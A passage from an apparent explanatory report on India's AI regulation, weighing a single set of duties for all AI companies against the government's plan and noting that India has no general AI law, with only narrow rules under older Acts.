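| One set of duties for all AI companies, whatever their size or sector | Breaks the plan, which rejects an omnibus law at every stage |

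The framework that officials described in April is closest to the last of these, because it would cover everyone, including developers of small models and chatbots. Vaishnaw's emphasis on safety in October could lead to a narrower framework, but the industries he listed span most of the economy. For now, India has narrow rules under older Acts and no general AI law. This is what the economists advised, but it happened more because of a missed deadline than a decision to wait.
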